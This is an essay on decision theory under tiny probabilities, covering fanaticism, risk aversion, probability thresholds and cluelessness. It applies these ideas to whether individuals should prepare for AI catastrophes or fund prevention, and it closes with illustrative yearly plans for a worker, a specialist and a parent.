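In daily life, people easily avoid being too timid or too reckless. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives an example of each: it is too timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow from a loan shark because a lottery ticket might win. Avoiding both extremes becomes difficult when payoffs can grow without limit.

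Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option they started with and less money.

The problems with timidity are less obvious. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000 when it switches on, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer makes 1,000 such changes, each of which multiplies the number usually saved by ten and lowers the number saved in a failure by one, while the chance of failure stays at 1%. The final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody if it fails. A timid theory can deny that this is better than the original machine, but only by rejecting at least one change that looked obviously good.

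Fanaticism has problems too. Given weak further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any finite good. Being unsure about fanaticism doesn't help much. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who gives it any credence, and who handles uncertainty between theories by maximizing expected utility, will have to act like a fanatic.

### A defence of fanaticism

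Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* starts with a donor who has $2,000 and can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that could be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives, so expected value favours it. Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive but accepts it because he thinks the ways of avoiding it are worse.

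One reason is that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Wilkinson cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance is 1 in a million. Many people also consider an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

His stronger arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how good the world can be. The value of saving a life then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, so a donor choosing a charity would need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. In some cases, a person who rejects fanaticism also knows they would prefer one option to another whatever they learned about such events, yet doesn't prefer it before learning about them.

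These arguments are good reasons not to dismiss fanaticism as absurd. But poor intuitions about tiny probabilities are also a reason to distrust a donor's estimate of one in 4 billion. Fanaticism is also an unreliable argument for AI safety work, because a fanatic who funds it would have to drop it for any project with a much smaller chance of a sufficiently larger gain.

### Whether the stakes have to be astronomical

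Even if we count only people now alive, $10,000 does more good through prevention than through the global health charity, as long as the estimate of prevention's effect is no more than 34 times too high.

Bostrom has used a figure of 10¹⁶ for future lives on Earth. If the donor counts all of them, the same $10,000 saves an expected 83 million lives, and prevention is still better even if the estimate is 40 million times too high. The donor's reasoning is then much like Pascal's wager, since almost no evidence about the project could change the decision.

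Someone who counts only present people can reject fanaticism and still donate to prevention. They can save at most 8.2 billion lives, so if they could instead save two lives for certain, they should refuse any chance smaller than about 1 in 4.1 billion. They could even hold that the value of saving lives levels off somewhere far above 8.2 billion. They would then turn down some of the devil's later swaps but still choose prevention over the global health charity.

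### Ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. It lets Pascal ignore a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, however much the mugger promises.

The threshold is hard to choose. Monton's is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would not exclude the $300 donation, because the donation's chance of mattering is 500,000 times larger. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. That would exclude both the donation and the $300 kit, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving its owner. Someone who wants to keep the kit and ignore the donation needs a threshold between those two probabilities, such as one in a million.

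Applying that threshold to seat belts leads to a bad decision. A 37 km drive carries about a one in ten million chance of death. If driving without a belt would double that risk, wearing one has a one in ten million chance of saving the driver's life. A driver using the threshold would ignore that chance on every trip and never wear a belt. Over 10,000 such drives, this would add about a 1 in 1,000 risk of death.

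The same threshold would remove the reason to vote to change the result of a national election, if one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it. It would also stop donors from giving even when their combined donations would have a much larger chance of success. Suppose 200,000 people each consider giving $10,000 to prevention, and the cost per microdoom stays at $1.2 million. Each donation would have a 1 in 120 million chance of preventing extinction, which every donor would ignore. Together, their $2 billion would have a 1 in 600 chance.

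A defender could apply the threshold to a whole policy instead of a single act. That works for seat belts because the same driver makes all 10,000 choices. It works less well for donors, because someone who gives $10,000 every year for 40 years still has only a 1 in 3 million chance of making the difference and doesn't control what the other 199,999 people do.

The rule may not apply to the donation, because thresholds usually concern the probability of an outcome. If the chance of extinction is 5% without the $10,000 donation, it is about 4.9999992% with it. Both figures are far above any plausible threshold, and only the difference between them, which is the donor's effect, is tiny. Pascal's case is different, because the mugger's magic is almost certainly unreal whatever Pascal does.

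The answer also depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could be a single outcome with a 50% chance, or a huge number of slightly different lives that each have a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution, except to break ties. But their rule still has the strange result that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, if it is just below the threshold, never ranks above a chance of creating one life that is just over it.

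### Two things to be averse to

Risk aversion is a more familiar reason for departing from expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems perfectly sensible.

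Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* allows for this. In place of the probability p of getting at least a given amount, a risk-averse person calculates with a smaller number, R(p). If R(p) = p^1.5, Sheila's 50% chance counts as 35%, so the gamble is worth only as much to her as 35 species for certain.

The theory can support opposite choices about catastrophe, depending on what the person is averse to. Someone who worries about how the world goes gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, including extinction, while someone who worries that their own effort will achieve nothing gives less weight to long shots, including most chances of preventing extinction.

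The table compares three ways to spend $300, with every life counted equally. The kit has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving one life, the donation to prevention has a 1 in 4 billion chance of saving 8.2 billion, and the global health donation has a 6% chance of saving one. The values in each row are relative to the kit's, which is set at 1.

| What the person is averse to | Kit | Prevention | Global health |
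|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain expected value) | 1 | 41,000 | 1,200 |
| Bad outcomes for the world, R(p) = p² | 1 | 41,000–82,000 | 600–1,200 |
| Achieving nothing, R(p) = p^1.5 | 1 | 92 | 42,000 |
| Achieving nothing, R(p) = p² | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 million |

The row for bad outcomes uses a 5% chance of extinction, at which a small increase in the chance of survival counts for 1.9 times its size. The kit may get a similar boost because it helps in a pandemic, which is also a bad outcome for the world, so prevention's value relative to the kit rises by at most a factor of two.

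Aversion to achieving nothing has a far larger effect. Under plain expected value, someone should buy the kit before donating to prevention unless they value a stranger's life at more than 1/41,000 of their own. With R(p) = p^1.5, that threshold rises to 1/92. With R(p) = p², even a person who values everyone equally should choose the kit over prevention, though they should choose the global health charity over both. So this attitude supports preparation mainly for people who care little about strangers, because the charity gives those who care a lot a much better way to be fairly sure of helping.

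It's hard to justify this attitude in charity, because the people in danger don't care whose money saves them. It can also lead donors to defeat their own aims. With R(p) = p^1.5, a donor with $10,000 rates the global health charity about 320 times as highly as prevention. But suppose 200,000 such donors pooled their money. Giving it to the global health charity would save 400,000 lives. Giving it to prevention would provide a 1 in 600 chance of saving everyone, which they would value as much as saving about 560,000 lives for certain. The group would therefore choose prevention, even though each donor would reject it when deciding alone.

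In 2023 Rethink Priorities compared several risk attitudes in much more detail. It modelled 12 hypothetical ways of spending $100 million on existential risk and counted only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. Without risk aversion, a project had to lower the risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to do ten times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. That is $6.7 million per microdoom, so a project that costs $1.2 million per microdoom would easily meet that standard.

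With risk aversion, the results depended heavily on how reliable a project was:

- For donors averse to making no difference or doing harm, projects with a 45% chance of backfiring if they had any effect became worse than doing nothing, even at slight levels of aversion. Projects with a 10% chance of backfiring remained worthwhile at small to moderate levels, but most were no longer ten times better than bed nets.
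- Some donors count a lower probability of catastrophe as an achievement in itself, whether or not their money turns out to be decisive. For them, reliable projects kept a high value. At the stronger level of aversion, though, only reliable projects that lowered the risk by more than about three basis points per billion dollars beat bed nets.
- For donors averse to bad outcomes for the world, existential risk work gained on other causes, but not by enough to change the main conclusions.

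Rethink Priorities assumed that every project did some good on average, and it also chose the chances of success. Its results are therefore better evidence of how attitudes to risk change the ranking of projects than of what any real project achieves. They suggest that a risk-averse donor should look for projects that are very unlikely to backfire, even if others would do more good on average.

### When risk aversion seems to favour extinction

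*Longtermists* believe that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. They consider extinction terrible mainly because it would prevent a vast number of good lives. But survival could also lead to a vast number of bad lives, and Pettigrew argues that this is a problem for risk-averse longtermists. The table shows his illustrative figures for a donation to a charity trying to secure a long and happy future.

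| Future | Value | Probability | Change from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 in 10 billion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest | +2 in 10 billion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 in 10 billion |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 in 10 billion |

The donation raises the probability of the happy future three times as much as that of the miserable one, so it has a higher expected value than doing nothing. Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory, with R(p) = pⁿ and n above 1.5. Even at n = 1.5, an increase in the probability of the miserable future counts about 1,000 times as much as the same increase for the happy one, because the miserable future is the worst outcome and the happy one is the best. Under this theory, the donation is worse than doing nothing, and giving to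 an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity is better.

He also argues that this might apply even to people who like risk. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous section, and three of them would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should descend, because a fall would injure people who didn't want to take the risk. If decisions for all of humanity should also favour the more cautious, a risk-loving donor would have to choose as if they were risk-averse.

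Pettigrew calls the conclusion troubling and considers several ways to resist it. One is to say that art, science and the existence of thinking beings make long futures better, apart from any happiness they contain, which he considers possible but a little ad hoc. Another is to reject Buchak's theory, since it can lead Sheila to make two safe choices that give her 98 species when two risky ones would have guaranteed 100. He replies that if she knows she will face both choices, the theory leads her to take the risky pair.

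A better objection is that Buchak's theory gets much of its support from matching how sensible, cautious people choose. Very few of them would end humanity to avoid a one in a billion chance of a miserable future. Defenders can answer that expected value also has strange implications when the stakes are this large, but that is a reason to distrust both theories here rather than to follow Buchak's.

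The argument also depends on counting the far future. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, extinction is close to the worst thing that could happen, so aversion to bad outcomes makes preventing it more valuable, by a factor of about 1.5 with a 5% risk and R(p) = p^1.5. The exception is someone who thinks that people now alive could face something worse than death, and that preventing extinction would make it more likely.

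### Mistakes in the value of the future

David Thorstad can challenge longtermists without rejecting expected value, because he thinks they often calculate it with the wrong numbers. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) starts with the difference between cumulative risk and the risk in one period. Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives, if 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years. But that many people will live only if humanity survives every century of that time. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, and nobody today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now.

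The second mistake is to ignore *background risk*. Preventing an engineered pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. In one published model, biosecurity spending cost $18–50 per year of life saved, which is less than the roughly $100 that good global health work costs. When Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rose to $7,100–20,000. When he also assumed that the spending lowered the risk only in this century, the cost rose to $35,000–100,000.

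The third concerns population. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only another 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born. Longtermists often assume instead that people will fill the Earth, or the galaxy, to capacity. Such a low birth rate would cut the 90 billion people at stake in the student's career calculator to fewer than 40 billion, even before adding any background risk.

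Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reaches an odder conclusion, that a high risk can make prevention less valuable. Suppose each century of human life is worth v and the chance of extinction in each century is always r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is v/r, which at 20% is only five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The gain is therefore

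f × r × (v/r) = f × v

Removing the whole of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk was 20% or 2%.

Longtermists can reply that the present is unusually dangerous. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. For a donor who cares about future generations, the value of a donation can differ 200-fold depending on who is right.

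These objections mostly don't apply to a calculation limited to people now alive. Future birth rates and the risk in distant centuries don't affect it. Background risk matters a little, because someone saved from AI might still die in another catastrophe, but a 20% risk per century lowers the chance of surviving the next 40 years by only about 8%. The timing of a project matters more, since work that lowers the risk only after 2100 will help very few people alive today.

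### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations use a single probability for each outcome, but we may not know enough to choose one. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes two sorts of ignorance in "Cluelessness" (2016). In *simple* cluelessness, an act could have huge unforeseen effects, but there's no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. For example, helping someone across the road might change who meets whom and therefore who is born. These possibilities cancel out, so they needn't affect the decision. In *complex* cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large benefits and others to expect large harms, with no good way to weigh them against each other.

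Buying tinned food mostly involves simple cluelessness. Much AI safety work involves complex cluelessness, because it may both make AI safer and speed up its development. Funding bed nets instead doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because saving children's lives can change population growth and much else in ways that are hard to value.

Someone in this position can use a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose a donor thinks that $300 spent on prevention could do anything from saving nine expected lives, at $267,000 per microdoom, to costing two. They think the same sum given to global health saves between 0.03 and 0.06. For the kit, they use the full range of low and high inputs from the earlier example. (The range for global health and the possible harm are illustrative.)

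A common cautious rule is to judge each option by its worst case, meaning its lowest expected value on any probability in the set. For the kit, the result depends on whether the person applies the rule to the kit's benefit or to their own total loss. The kit removes between half a micromort, worth $5, and 1,250 micromorts, so someone who looks at its lowest benefit would keep their $300. If they look at their total loss instead, the worst case is the most dangerous pandemic in the set. Without the kit, they face 2,500 micromorts, an expected loss of $25,000. With a kit that cuts the risk by only 5%, the loss including its price is $24,050, so they should buy it. Looking at total loss makes more sense for insurance, since people buy it to limit how bad things can get.

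A more permissive rule rejects an option only if some alternative is better under every probability in the set. The table shows what each rule recommends for the $300, compared with keeping it. The entries for the two donations assume the person has already decided to spend the money on helping others.

| Rule | Kit | Prevention | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the middle estimate | Buy | Donate | Donate, but prevention does more |
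| Worst case for what the money achieves | Don't buy | Don't donate | Donate |
| Worst case for how things turn out | Buy | Don't donate | Donate |
| Reject only what is worse on every probability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Both worst-case rules reject prevention, however large its possible benefit, because the set includes harm. A project that the donor was sure wouldn't backfire would be better than keeping the money, even at $1.2 billion per microdoom, though at that price global health would still do more good. A cautious donor should therefore check how a project might do harm before refining the estimate of how much good it does.

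## Dividing a year's time and money

Preparation and prevention compete for the same money, but they could also affect each other. Buying a respirator is less worthwhile if owning it makes someone feel safe enough to stop writing to lawmakers, and more worthwhile if it makes the danger feel real and leads them to write more.

### Whether buying protection weakens prevention

In *Shopping our way to safety*, the sociologist Andrew Szasz (2007) is pessimistic about people buying their own protection. He calls bottled water, gated suburbs and home shelters "inverted quarantine", because people isolate themselves from a danger instead of isolating the danger. Lott (2008), in a review of the book titled *Shop Till You Drop?*, identifies two of Szasz's main complaints, that the protection doesn't always work and that people who buy it stop pressing for solutions that would protect everyone.

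Lott responds with the example of the ozone layer. Health campaigns urged people to use sunscreen, yet governments still restricted the chemicals destroying the ozone. So private protection doesn't always prevent public action, though it could still weaken it.

*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in a laboratory game. Players in groups of four had an average of 90 units each and faced a threat that would take whatever they hadn't spent. A group could pay 180 units to protect everyone, or each player could buy private protection. With no private option, 78% of groups bought the shared protection. When private protection cost 45 units and all players had equal resources, no group bought the shared protection and 93% of players bought their own.

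This result supports Szasz less strongly than it seems to, because 45 units is exactly a quarter of 180. Private protection cost each player no more than a fair share of the shared solution, and it didn't depend on anyone else paying. Cooperation also declined when private protection cost more than that, which is more worrying because it means some players paid extra to protect only themselves.

The game's private protection also worked perfectly, but no kit protects anyone from extinction, so an informed person who buys a respirator still needs prevention as much as before. Szasz's argument is more worrying for survivable catastrophes, and for rich people who think a bunker will save them, since their money and influence could help a campaign most.

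Players' expectations of each other also matter. In *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas* (Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother, 2024), 70 groups first played a different game, with payoffs that either rewarded or discouraged trust. Groups whose members had learned to trust each other were then 34 percentage points more likely to reach a shared solution. Someone worried that their commitment will fade could therefore agree with a few friends that they will all donate or write letters.

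Most of the other evidence comes from research on climate change. Political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people in Japan, where a national campaign had encouraged energy saving after the Fukushima nuclear accident. People who checked off the energy-saving steps they had taken were about 13% less likely to support a carbon tax, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Werfel's study, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), suggests that household efforts make people think there has already been enough progress. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar effect in agriculture.

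The effect is smaller and less reliable in the US. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, gave people a similar checklist. In the first study, the checklist slightly lowered support for a carbon tax, but only when the description of the tax emphasised the cost to individuals. In the second, 45% of people who completed the checklist supported the tax, compared with 49.8% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Pooling the studies gave a small drop, about an eighth of a standard deviation. When people also wrote about how their habits reflected their values and identity, support rose to 57%.

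*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) similarly recommends presenting personal actions as steps towards a larger goal. Other experiments found no harm. In three US surveys described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, reminding people of what they had already done didn't make them less willing to act collectively. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, randomly assigned some of 125 participants to adopt a new green habit for three weeks. This group became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, though most other effects were small.

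Saving energy is an imperfect comparison because it reduces emissions, which gives people some reason to feel they have done their share, while storing water does nothing to make AI safer. A closer comparison is adaptation, which limits the damage from climate change without slowing it. *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) reports an experiment in which some Norwegian farmers watched a short video about protecting their own farms by planting cover crops. Afterwards, 75% of them supported a national plan to cut farm emissions, compared with 54% of farmers who saw no video.

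In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found a similar increase among political moderates in their first experiment but not in their second. Neither experiment found evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for prevention. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air, raises the same worry, but *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation* found little effect in either direction in a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people.

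These results suggest that preparing for an AI disaster would have a small effect on support for prevention, and could either raise or lower it. But participants in the adaptation studies only read or watched something, so the studies can't show how someone feels after buying protection.

Even a small effect could matter. Suppose buying a kit makes someone five percentage points less likely to spend ten hours contacting Michigan lawmakers, roughly the gap in Sparkman and colleagues' second study. By the middle estimate, those hours would save four lives in expectation, so buying the kit means 0.2 fewer expected lives saved. Someone who values a stranger's life at 1/2,000 of their own would put that loss at $1,000, five times the kit's $200 surplus. At 1/50,000, the loss is $40. An equal effect in the other direction would add the same amounts to the kit's value. The safest approach is to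 make the donation or arrange the letter-writing before ordering the kit.

Some preparation directly conflicts with prevention. One commenter on *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* thought the best way to prepare for a slow collapse would be to invest in AI now and buy supplies later with the profits, but refused to do so because it would increase the risk of extinction.

### The fallout shelters of 1961

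Americans faced a similar choice during the Cold War. On 25 July 1961, President Kennedy warned an audience of 50 million about the crisis over Berlin, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980). He also urged them to prepare for a nuclear attack, and demand for home shelters soared. Bishop's *The Struggle to Sell Survival* describes one company that claimed to be selling 200 a week. Within about two years, an estimated 600 shelter companies had filed for bankruptcy.

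Cost was one obstacle. A concrete-block shelter could cost more than $10,000 in today's money, according to Design Observer's *Better Homes & Bunkers*. Many people also doubted that shelters would work and distrusted the people selling them. One man asked the civil defence office why he would want to buy "a tomb for the wife and kid". Others objected that only some families could afford protection. A draft government pamphlet suggested escaping by boat, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained that it was a design for "saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats".

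Meanwhile, campaigners were trying to stop nuclear tests. In November 1961 thousands of women in dozens of American cities joined a protest called Women Strike for Peace. In August 1963 the US, the UK and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Szasz thinks many arms-control agreements of the period happened because Americans had rejected private shelters. Lott replies that the Soviets may instead have agreed because they were alarmed by how many Americans seemed ready to sit out a war in garden shelters. He adds that many families hid their shelters, so there may have been more shelters than Szasz thinks. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both governments, explains the treaty at least as well as either theory.

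Successful prevention may also have reduced the demand for preparation. Bishop mentions the historian Robert Jacobs's argument that people worried less about survival once the tests were out of sight. The shelter boom and the protests grew out of the same fear, so their timing can't show whether one weakened the other. But the campaigners had an advantage in asking for something specific, because anyone could tell whether governments had agreed to it. People worried about AI could do the same.

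### What preparation can add

Some opponents of nuclear weapons showed how serious they were by refusing to prepare. In the 1950s police repeatedly arrested the Catholic activist Dorothy Day for refusing to take shelter during air-raid drills, according to The American Conservative. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* expresses the hope that preparing can send the same message. The writer's friends don't take the writer's warnings about AI seriously, partly because they think someone who believed them would behave differently.

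A signal is convincing when it requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't mean it wouldn't make. A $300 kit is a weak signal because plenty of people own one in case of storms. Learning to live without electricity is a much bigger sacrifice, but the would-be survivalist admits that it could make the warnings look like a conspiracy theory. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was probably a better signal, since he gave up valuable shares and the sacrifice was clearly about AI. No experiment has compared these signals, so the possible effect on other people is a poor reason to buy more supplies than one's household needs.

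Preparation can also keep people working in a crisis. The experienced research manager's work saves roughly 160 expected lives a week, or 320 over two weeks. If there's a 5% chance of a two-week disruption, and $180 of food and water would preserve half of the manager's work during it, buying them would save 320 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 8 expected lives. The 5% and the half are illustrative. Donating the $180 would save about one. For people in jobs unrelated to prevention, this benefit of preparation is close to zero.

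Masks protect other people as well. Suppose a mask cuts someone's chance of infection from 30% to 15%, each infected person infects two others, and 1% of infected people die. If there's a 2% chance of such a pandemic, the mask removes 30 micromorts from the wearer's risk and 60 from the risks of the people they would have infected, assuming nobody else would have infected them. A buyer with an altruism weight of 1 in 2,000 would value those 60 micromorts at only 30 cents if the people were strangers. But many of them would be relatives, friends and colleagues, whom most people value much more. The mask protects others mainly by keeping the wearer healthy. The 3M 6200 series has a valve that lets breath out unfiltered, so it does much less for people nearby if the wearer is already infected.

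### Six steps

The following order suits most people who care about strangers and think prevention has some chance of working.

1. Cover ordinary emergencies. A week of food, water and essential medicine is worth having whatever happens with AI, and so is enough cash for a surprise bill.
2. Buy the cheap measures that help in many disasters. These include a respirator that fits, unique passwords and two-factor authentication. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* also suggests an offline copy of important documents and photographs.
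3. Set a limit on further preparation, in hours as well as money, before shopping for anything else. Exceed it only for a purchase that does more good than the next dollar of prevention.
4. Choose a form of prevention that fits your skills.
5. Write down how it could do harm. If you can't think of a way, ask someone who disagrees with the project. Choose something else if the harm looks about as likely and as large as the benefit.
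6. Set a date for reviewing the plan, and decide what would make you review it sooner.

The fourth step is also open to people who aren't technical researchers. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours says that many AI safety organisations have more trouble finding people for management, hiring, accounting and communications than finding technical researchers. People who don't want to change careers can donate, correct misconceptions about AI or help build political support for regulation.

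Todd uses METR, which tests AI models, as an example of the value of donations. METR has about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. A lot of valuable work therefore isn't getting done, but donations will help only if METR can use them to hire people.

Good reasons for an early review include a new diagnosis, a lost job, reports of an unusual outbreak abroad, and a state AI bill nearing a close vote. A new forecast matters only if it would change a decision. A rise in the chance of a severe pandemic from 2% to 3%, for example, makes no difference to someone who already owns a kit.

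### Three plans for a year

These plans are for a salaried worker, a specialist with policy or machine-learning skills, and a parent with little savings. The worker and the specialist already have emergency savings. The hours, sums and probabilities are illustrative.

| | Worker | Specialist | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | $1,000, 40 hours | $1,000, 200 hours | $480, 20 hours |
| Supplies and a mask | $300, 4 hours | $300, 4 hours | $150, 2 hours |
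| Online security | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Emergency savings | – | – | $330 |
| Donation | $700, 5 hours | – | – |
| Contacting lawmakers | 26 hours | – | 1 hour |
| Moving into safety work | – | $700, 190 hours | – |
| Review | 2 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Left free | – | – | 13 hours |

The worker lives in Michigan, where legislators are considering an AI safety bill. They spend five hours choosing a project to fund and asking what it would do without their money. At $1.2 million per microdoom, their $700 donation saves about five expected lives. They then spend four hours reading the bill and 22 hours finding people who will write to their legislators. At three letters an hour, they get 66 letters, which save nine or ten expected lives by the middle estimate. The letters should come from many districts, because extra letters to the same legislator may add little.

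If there were no state bill, the worker could campaign for a federal one, but 22 hours of campaigning would save less than a tenth of a life in expectation. They would do better to spend that time earning money, if they can. At $30 an hour they would have another $660 to donate, enough to save more than four lives in expectation. If they thought that averting a microdoom cost more than about $41 million, they should give to global health instead. Someone who already owns a good kit can donate the whole $1,000.

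The specialist buys the same kit but spends about four hours a week for most of the year trying to move into safety work. Todd suggests reading the essential material, then asking people at a target organisation what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. He also recommends completing a project to show employers and applying widely. The specialist could spend 40 hours on reading, 20 on conversations, 100 on the project and 30 on applications, and use the $700 for travel and unpaid leave.

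A policy specialist's project could be a public analysis of a current bill that explains which provisions matter and whether the bill would override stronger rules. A machine-learning specialist could test a model for a dangerous behaviour, but should be wary of projects that would mainly help a company improve its product.

Suppose the 190 hours raise the specialist's chance of getting a safety job by three percentage points, and that the career would avert 1.6 microdooms, the figure given earlier for a new graduate. The effort would avert 0.048 microdooms, or about 390 expected deaths. Freelancing for the same hours at $100 an hour and donating the $19,000 would avert about 130 expected deaths. Applying is therefore better if it raises the chance of a job by at least one percentage point.

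That isn't guaranteed in such a competitive field. For an experienced manager whose career would avert 9.6 microdooms, a sixth of a percentage point is enough. After the first 50 hours, the specialist should ask someone who hires for these jobs whether they have a realistic chance. If not, they can switch to freelancing and donating.

The parent can spare $40 a month and puts most of it into savings, because a broken boiler could force the family into expensive debt. A person with so little money might reasonably value avoiding a micromort at $2 instead of $10. If a mask removes 30 micromorts, it's worth $60 to them, so a basic $50 mask is worth buying but a $120 set with spare filters isn't. A half-mask won't seal on a small child's face, but a parent who wears one outside is less likely to bring the disease home.

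The family spends another $40 on extra medicine and $60 on food and water. The food costs little in the long run if the family buys what it already eats and replaces what it uses. Online security takes the family as long as it takes the worker, and it may matter more because fraud could leave the family unable to pay the rent.

The parent also spends an hour writing to their two state legislators. If the legislature is considering a safety bill, the letters save about 0.3 expected lives by the middle estimate, as much as a donation of around $40, without using any of the family's savings. The other 13 hours are for the children or for rest. If a child needed daily medicine, the parent would buy a larger supply of it before buying the mask. If a dangerous outbreak were reported abroad, the parent should buy the mask immediately, even if that meant saving less that month.

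### Common mistakes

Some people buy supplies mainly to calm their anxiety. They tend to shop after alarming news, set no limit and leave masks in their packaging. In 1961 worried Americans jammed the phone lines of civil defence offices, and a Chicago company advertised a $200 shelter that could double as a hobby room. Feeling calmer is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that a purchase makes anyone safer. Working on prevention can also calm people. Todd says he feels less stressed when he is doing his part, but he could feel that way even if his work achieved nothing.

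Another mistake is to treat a forecast as a date. Todd mentions an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that there's a 60% chance AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. That leaves a 40% chance that it happens later or never, so someone with no plan for 2029 is making this mistake.

The Berlin crisis also had a date. Kennedy warned that the Soviets might end American access to the city on 31 December 1961. The day passed without a war, and a family that had spent its savings expecting one would have regretted it. But throwing away emergency supplies in January would also have been a mistake, because the Cuban missile crisis came less than ten months later.

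The most damaging mistake is giving up savings or relationships because of one estimate of the risk. Warning signs include making an irreversible decision based on one person's number, telling a partner only afterwards, and avoiding friends who disagree. One test is to divide the estimate by ten and see whether the decision still makes sense. Buying a week of food clearly would, but emptying a pension or leaving a partner over AI probably wouldn't. Relationships also help with both preparation and prevention, because friends and neighbours can share supplies in a crisis and are the most likely to agree to write a letter.

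It's also easy to mistake activity for results. In Byfuglien and colleagues' experiment, 49% of the Norwegian farmers said they intended to apply for the cover-crop subsidy, but only 16% did. The video used in the experiment increased support for climate policy but didn't make farmers any more likely to apply. Campaigners make the same mistake when they judge their success by how many people promised to help.

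One person can't expect to see a vote change because of their efforts, but they can check the steps leading up to it, such as whether a project used their donation to hire someone, or whether the people who promised to write did so. If only ten of the worker's 66 recruits sent a letter, the worker saved about one and a half lives in expectation with those 22 hours, instead of nine or ten. In that case, the worker should find a better way to recruit people next year, or earn and donate the money instead.
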